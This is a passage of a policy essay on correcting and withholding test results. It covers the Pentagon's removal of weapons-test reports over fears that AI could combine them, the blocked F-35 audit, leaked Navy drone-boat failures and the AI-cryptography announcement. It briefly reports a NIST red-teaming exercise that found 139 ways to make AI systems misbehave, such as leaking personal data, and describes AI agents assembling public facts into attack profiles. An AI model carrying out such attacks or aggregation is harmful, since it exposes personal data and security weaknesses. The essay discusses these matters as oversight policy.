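Readers can calculate from the dates under "Discovery" that the company corrected the error six days after confirming it. Microsoft's customers had to learn its timeline from a government report. The entry also credits the outsider who found the mistake. A company might prefer to leave that out, but the credit gives other researchers a reason to report errors.

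Under "Effect on conclusions", the developer has to check whether the conclusions it drew from the old number still hold. Anthropic missed this step when it corrected the speed of the attack. The statement about the release decision needs particular care, because a regulator could later compare it with the developer's internal records.

Until someone has checked the explanation, the "Cause" entry should read "not yet known", which is more useful than a plausible story like the crash dump. Readers also learn little from an unexplained admission, such as Hamilton's statement that he "mis-spoke" about the Air Force drone.

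A checksum is a short code that a program calculates from a file. If anyone alters the file, the code will almost certainly change, so readers who saved the code in March can check whether the page still has the version they read. This works only if the company published the code with the original card, since a code calculated afterwards could belong to an altered file.

The developer should put the notice at the top of the new version and a short marker beside the corrected figure. It should also mark the wrong figure in a separate annotated copy of the old version, so that the original file and its checksum don't change. People who search for a phrase, and chatbots that extract a single paragraph, will then be more likely to find the warning with the number.

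A company that had to complete all thirteen fields of the full notice for every spelling mistake would soon stop correcting small errors. A line in the change log is enough for an error that could not affect anyone's understanding of the model. The full notice should be compulsory when a result, a stated cause, a safeguard or a conclusion changes. Someone other than the original section's author should decide whether a change is minor, because the author will be tempted to say it is.

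## Withholding test results on security grounds and keeping a record

A correction notice is of little use if readers can no longer find the document it corrects. On 30 July 2026 the US Defense Department removed the public links to 25 years of unclassified reports on its weapons tests. Its reason was that AI tools could combine details from the reports to reveal American weaknesses. Some test results have to stay secret, but an institution can usually withhold a report's contents without hiding that the report exists.

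### How weapons test results reach the public

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983. Soldiers and marines had died in Vietnam holding M16 rifles that were known to jam, a fault the military had not resolved in testing, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* (2026). According to Defense News, Congress took up live-fire testing in 1986 because of allegations that the Army had given it a false picture of how well an armoured troop carrier, the Bradley, performed. In 1994 it made DOT&E's director responsible for monitoring those tests too.

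An operational test is a field test under realistic combat conditions, with the kind of people who would use the weapon in war. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* sets out how the results travel:

1. The Army, Navy and Air Force run their tests and promptly send DOT&E the results. The director may send observers and may see any record in the department that the work requires.
2. The director passes safety concerns to the manager of the weapons programme in time to affect decisions about buying the weapon.
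3. The director drafts a yearly report, which must also assess any departures from the planned tests. The services may comment, but the director can publish without their comments if they miss the deadline.
4. By 31 January the report goes to the Secretary of Defense, the services and Congress.
5. If that report is restricted, Congress must receive at the same time a version that "does not require safeguarding or dissemination controls".

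The wording of the last step dates from 2022. Until then the law required an unclassified version, which could still be labelled "controlled unclassified information", meaning material that is not secret but that officials may keep from the public. Defense Daily reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren had protested to the previous defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, about a plan to give officials and lawmakers a more specific version of the report under that label. Congress then changed the law so that the required version could not carry the label.

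Another section of the U.S. Code requires the department to post on a public website, "to the maximum extent practicable", any report it must by law send to Congress. Before December 2013 it had to supply such reports only on request. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) called the change a "slight but welcome incremental reform".

### A smaller office and a missing archive

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and end its contractor support, projecting savings of $300 million a year. The number of posts had risen to 45 by January 2026, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress.

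GAO found that the remaining staff had taken on more programmes than they could handle, some in fields they did not know. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on the contract with the outside institute that managed the data. Staff told GAO that the cuts made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with "undocumented" shortfalls. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) notes that this is a warning about risk, and that GAO identified no weapon that had reached troops with an undetected fault.

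The number of programmes under the office's oversight also fell, from 265 to 173 by GAO's count and from 251 to 152 according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a private watchdog group. The office issues new oversight lists irregularly, so the two counts may come from different dates. Checking this requires the old lists, but the office's website no longer links to those either.

Congress had asked for a report on how the reorganisation affected testing, and by May 2026 the office had missed the deadline. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) was also late. It is dated March, but the law sets a deadline of 31 January.

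Amy Henninger, the office's director, then ordered the removal of the archive, according to Babel, a Ukrainian news site citing Bloomberg. A defence official told Responsible Statecraft that the reports had moved to a secure network for "authorized personnel supporting the defense mission". Readers now need a Common Access Card, which the department issues to military, government and contractor staff after an FBI background check.

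POGO found that the files were still on the same public website on 17 August, 18 days after the links disappeared, and that anyone could open many of them by using a search engine or entering a known address. POGO put its own copies online.

### Whether the removal was lawful

POGO argues that the removal appears to break federal law. It has a good case, though its analysis omits an exception in the publication law. The department need not post a report if the Secretary determines that national security requires keeping some of its contents from the public. Hegseth could rely on that exception, but it requires a determination by the Secretary, and the department does not mention one in its statement about a "proactive measure" to strengthen security.

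The duty to post online also covers only reports sent to Congress after 26 December 2013, roughly the latest 13 of the yearly reports. The department may therefore have had no duty under this law to keep the older half of the archive online. The law does not specify how long a report must stay up. The separate rules for the Government Publishing Office's collection of reports to Congress are stricter, since an agency generally needs a joint resolution of Congress to remove a report.

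Warren and Representative Donald Norcross demanded in August that Hegseth restore the reports at once. Their letter, released by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), relies on the law that created DOT&E. That law requires an unrestricted version for Congress but does not mention the public, so it supports their demand less strongly than the publication law does. The two laws are more persuasive together, because if a report needed no safeguards when it went to Congress, it is hard to see why the public should need a background check to read it, unless something has changed since.

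Congress may settle the question. The House passed its version of the 2027 defence bill on 22 July, eight days before the removal, according to POGO (2026). Bill Sponsor, a site that tracks legislation, lists the heading of section 212 in the June text as "Deputy Directors of Operational Test and Evaluation". The bill's 8 December text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), adds "availability of annual reports" to that heading, probably in response to the removal. How much public access this can restore depends on the meaning of "availability", because a report on the secure network is available to everyone with a card. An effective rule would require each report, including the older ones, to stay on an open website for a minimum time.

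### The security argument

The department said that adversaries could use AI to "compile disparate, unclassified data points" into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles". Intelligence officers call this the mosaic problem. It is serious because officials usually consider only whether a report is harmful on its own before clearing it for release, while adversaries will read it alongside everything else available.

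Suppose one annual report mentions that the radar on one class of ship works poorly in heavy rain. A later report mentions a planned software fix, and a budget document shows that Congress never funded it. A port authority's schedule then shows which ships of that class are going to a rainy part of the world. None of the four facts is secret, but together they suggest where and when to attack.

Until recently, the labour of combining published facts gave some protection. One hundred facts about a weapon make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. A team of analysts could examine only a small share of these, while AI agents can work through them all and look for supporting evidence. The yearly reports suit this kind of search because they cover the same programmes in a similar format, which makes it easy to notice a fault that appears in one edition and is never reported as fixed.

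A document can therefore become more dangerous even if its text stays the same. The officials who released the 2008 report could not have allowed for the AI models of 2026, so their decision doesn't prove that the report is safe now. Withholding such reports can still be useful even if China and Russia already have copies, because smaller states and armed groups may not have collected them, and even a government that has the old reports does not have next year's.

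### What the removal achieved

The removal almost certainly failed to keep the existing reports from a capable enemy. A foreign intelligence service needed to download each report only once during the years it was online. The Internet Archive, which stores copies of web pages, recorded the list of reports as late as 14 May 2026, and companies that train AI models on public web pages have probably collected many of the documents too. The department also left files on its own site while announcing that they were dangerous, which was a bad lapse if it believed they were.

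The security argument for withholding is much stronger for future reports, because nobody has copied those yet. But the official who spoke to Responsible Statecraft would not say whether they would appear only on the secure network.

The department also had a more careful option under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009 to govern classified information. The order allowed officials to classify a collection of unclassified facts if the combination revealed something harmful that the separate facts did not, but they had to be able to describe the damage. Using this option would have forced somebody to decide which combinations were dangerous, and probably to leave most of the archive alone.

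A redacted version could keep a good deal. Take an invented finding:

> In 14 of 60 trials, the vehicle lost its control link when the jammer operated between two stated frequencies at a range of less than nine kilometres. The contractor has not fixed the fault.

An enemy would want the frequencies and the range. Congress and the public mostly need to know that the vehicle failed in 14 of 60 trials under jamming and that the fault remains. The department might reasonably delay releasing even that until crews had a workaround. Redaction removes the details that would help an enemy most, but it does not fully answer the mosaic argument, because someone could still combine the failure rate with information from elsewhere. Redaction is also slow, and DOT&E has lost many of the people who could do it.

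Journalists, voters, academics and anyone in Congress without an access card lose easy access to the test reports. An employee of the company that built a faulty weapon may keep it if they have a card and a reason to look. Lawmakers still receive the yearly report, but they will find it harder to argue about a weapon with constituents and outside experts who haven't read it. The people who lose access could also have used AI to search the archive, for example for every fault that testers reported three years in a row and nobody fixed.

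The department removed the reports on every programme at once, including any that had done well, so the removal is weak evidence about any particular weapon. Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center, a think tank, therefore went too far when he told Responsible Statecraft that the need to hide the information was "proof positive" that American weapons are "garbage". Winslow Wheeler, a former congressional budget analyst, made a more useful criticism, which restoring the links would not address. He said the reports had already become much less informative than they were under the Bush and Obama administrations.

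### The F-35 audit

In July 2026 the department also blocked the release of a GAO audit of the F-35 fighter, saying it contained controlled unclassified information, according to Responsible Statecraft. The F-35 is widely criticised for its cost, delays and poor combat readiness. In 2025 the House Armed Services Committee considered a proposal for GAO to keep reviewing the fighter every year until production ends.

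Secrecy could work better here because the audit was new and had not already been on a public website for years. The audit may well contain details that would help an enemy, but GAO often handles such details by giving Congress the full text and publishing a version without them. Readers of the public version then know that a fuller one exists. Blocking the whole audit also withholds findings about costs and late deliveries, which are of far more interest to taxpayers than to an enemy.

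Published GAO work on the F-35 can influence legislation. The December defence bill has a section on carrying out GAO's recommendations about the technical data needed to maintain the aircraft and the bonuses in its contracts. According to Babel, Bloomberg described DOT&E's reports and GAO's yearly assessments as the main public source of information on major weapons programmes, so restrictions on both offices leave outsiders with little to compare.

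### Results that came out through the press

The public knows about the F-35 audit because the department openly refused to release it. Two other sets of results became known only because someone talked to a reporter.

In October 2024 a few dozen researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Virginia. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, helped organise the exercise. Wired reported in August 2025 that the teams found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, such as leaking personal data. They also found that parts of NIST's own guide to AI risks were too vague to use in testing. NIST completed a report on the exercise near the end of the Biden administration but never published it. According to Wired's sources, it was one of several AI documents that the agency held back for fear of clashing with the incoming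 administration.

NIST did not announce that it had a report or give a reason for keeping it, so this case does not count as withholding in the sense used here. The reason Wired heard was that the report might annoy the next administration, which has nothing to do with security. An official would find it awkward to write that in a public register, which is a good argument for requiring officials to record a reason. Without the delay, companies that were using the same guide to test their products could have learned which parts did not work.

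Reuters, which had obtained videos, reported in August 2025 that during a US Navy test off California, one drone boat stalled and another struck its side, vaulted over its deck and crashed back into the water. In an earlier trial, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the sea. The captain was rescued and declined medical treatment. Reuters' sources blamed both software failures and human error, including a breakdown in communication between systems on the boats and autonomy software from another supplier. The Navy and the boats' makers declined to comment on the incidents.

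The public therefore has a vivid account of two failures but doesn't know how many trials went well, what the official cause was or what the Navy changed. Videos of a collision reveal little about the failure rate. A three-sentence statement from the Navy giving the date, the injuries and the state of the investigation would have told an enemy hardly anything that the videos did not, and might have made the programme look less chaotic.

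### Announcing a secret: weaknesses in cryptography

In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had a much stronger reason for secrecy, because their models had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank payments, passwords and private messages. The companies told the US government and did not publish the details. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the government, had asked both companies to pause this research.

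In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, dated 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause, and they said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. In the same week, US officials urged organisations to move faster to newer encryption but said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

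Without describing an attack, the announcement let the public know that the findings exist, who holds them and roughly how urgent the danger is, and let the managers of computer systems know what to do about it. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed these findings were separate from the results Anthropic had published on 30 November on lattice cryptography, a newer kind of encryption. Without that confirmation, many readers would have assumed that the published papers covered all the findings.

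Even announcing that a cryptographic weakness exists, without giving details, helps others find it, because mathematicians and anyone with enough AI agents will search harder and longer once they know it is there. Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer, argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) for careful disclosure but against slowing research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If she is right, secrecy gives defenders some months to prepare before others find the same weaknesses, whatever the companies decide.

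The statement would have been better if it had set a date for the companies and the government to review what to publish, because a bank planning a costly change of systems needs to know whether it has six months or five years. Otherwise, the decision was more defensible than the Pentagon's because the findings were new, nobody outside had copied them, and the secrecy has an obvious end point, which is when enough organisations have changed their encryption.

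### What public incident databases can record

Public databases of AI failures preserve accounts that companies and agencies might prefer people to forget, but they can contain only information that somebody has made public. Anyone can send the AI Incident Database a link to a news story or another document. If its editors accept the incident, they give it a number and file later articles about it under the same number.

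The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor relies much more on software, which scans news from around the world, groups articles that seem to describe the same event, and labels the event an "incident" or, if no harm has followed, a "hazard". The monitor can therefore cover far more news than a few editors could read, but software can easily record a headline's claim without checking whether it is true.

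The OECD has an entry on the Pentagon's archive, *Pentagon Removes Public Access to Weapons Testing Reports Over AI-Driven Security Risks*. Its summary, labelled as AI-generated, repeats the department's reason for the removal. The explanation below the summary calls the danger "a credible potential risk" and classifies the event as an AI hazard. Neither passage mentions that the files were still accessible or that lawmakers had objected. The page lists the articles it draws on, and a disclaimer tells readers not to treat the entry as the OECD's official view. Even so, someone using the OECD's entries to count AI hazards in 2026 would include this event, although the only evidence of danger is the department's explanation for withholding its own test reports.

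Relying on news reports also distorts totals. Suppose reporters hear about half of all failures in consumer chatbots but only one in 50 failures in military trials. If each kind happens 100 times a year, a database built from news stories will contain 50 chatbot failures and two military ones. A reader who treats those totals as rates will conclude that chatbots fail 25 times as often as military systems. The totals can also rise because more journalists are covering AI, even if the systems haven't changed.

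The two leaked stories show how much public disclosure depends on luck. The drone-boat trials became public because somebody gave Reuters the videos, and the NIST exercise because participants and officials were willing to talk. Under the AI Incident Database's rules, however, the exercise's 139 findings would probably count as "issues" rather than incidents, since researchers produced them in a test. The reporting programme proposed for the Defense Department would collect reports of events like the boat collision from the people who saw them, though the public might never see those reports.

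### What a public entry for a secret result can contain

A short public entry could fill part of this gap, and the publication law already contains a rough model for one. Every 1 January and 1 July, the Defense Department must publish a list of the reports it was legally required to send to Congress in the previous six months, with each report's title, delivery date and legal basis. The exceptions that let the department keep a report offline do not mention this list.

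DOT&E has also acknowledged classified work without apparent harm. Its *Executive Summary* for fiscal year 2024 lists 47 published reports: 29 evaluations of systems, 17 special or legislative reports and one classified assessment of the country's missile defences. Readers can see that the assessment exists and which year it covers, and a member of Congress with the right clearance knows what to request.

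Software security has a more detailed precedent. In July 2025 Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used programs, began a trial in which it announces each new flaw about a week after reporting it to the maker. It publishes the maker's name, the product, the date of the report and the date its 90-day disclosure deadline expires, but withholds the technical details until later. Users learn that a repair should be coming, and the maker cannot drop it unnoticed.

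An entry for a secret AI test result needs five facts. The examples below are invented.

| Fact | Example | What it might give away | How to reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a result exists | Report 2026-31, autonomous vehicles | The programme, if there is only one of its kind | Use a broader class, such as "vehicles" |
| Date | Second half of 2026 | The exercise, if outsiders saw it take place | Give a half-year instead of a day |
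| Severity | Level 3 of 4: could have killed someone, but nobody was hurt | That a weapon now in use has a serious fault | Wait until its crews have a safe way to work round the fault |
| Holder | DOT&E, with copies at two congressional committees | Very little | Name the office, not a person |
| Review date | 1 January 2028 | When a repair is due | Use the same interval for every entry |

Severity is the hardest of these to publish and the most valuable. Armies keep good results secret too, so the existence of a report doesn't show whether the test went badly. The office should define its severity levels before it has a result to classify, or it will be tempted to define them in a way that makes its own failures look less serious.

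The review date keeps a temporary secret from becoming permanent through neglect. On that date the holder should publish the report, publish part of it, or renew the secrecy and set a new date. The 2009 order on classified information required officials to set a date or event for release, normally within 10 years. That is too long for a test of an AI model, because the developer may replace the model within months. One year would be a better starting point. The entry should show how many times the holder has renewed the secrecy.

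The holder should also give a brief reason, such as "fault not yet repaired" or "would reveal the range of a sensor". The same 2009 order barred officials from classifying information to conceal an administrative error or prevent embarrassment. Publishing the reason makes that rule easier to enforce, because anyone who later reads the full report can check whether the reason was true.

A checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters a file, would let readers confirm years later that the released report is the one the office wrote at the time. If the report is very short, an outsider could guess its wording and test each guess against the code. The office can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before calculating the checksum, and releasing the string with the report.

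Sometimes an agency cannot safely admit even that a result exists. If only one programme could have produced it, or the programme is secret, any public entry would reveal the secret. American agencies have refused to "confirm or deny" the existence of certain records since a 1970s case about the Glomar Explorer, a ship the CIA had used to recover a Soviet submarine. Results that must be hidden in this way could go in a closed register for lawmakers with security clearances, while the public sees only the total number of closed entries, perhaps rounded. AI companies would rarely need this exception for tests of their own models. But an entry that omits a company's name might still identify it, as might California's yearly summaries.

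An office determined to conceal a failure would leave it out of the register, so somebody independent has to compare the entries with the tests actually run. An inspector general could do this for the Defense Department by randomly sampling test plans and requesting the result of each one. For a private company, outside investigators could state publicly whether the company's omissions affected their conclusions, as METR and Redwood did about OpenAI's redactions.

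The register should also list cancelled and shortened tests. The law already requires DOT&E's yearly report to assess departures from planned testing, and after the staff cuts, cancelled and shortened tests may matter more than any secret document. An office with too few people to evaluate a weapon will have no result to withhold, and an inspector who looks only at finished reports will not notice that one is missing.
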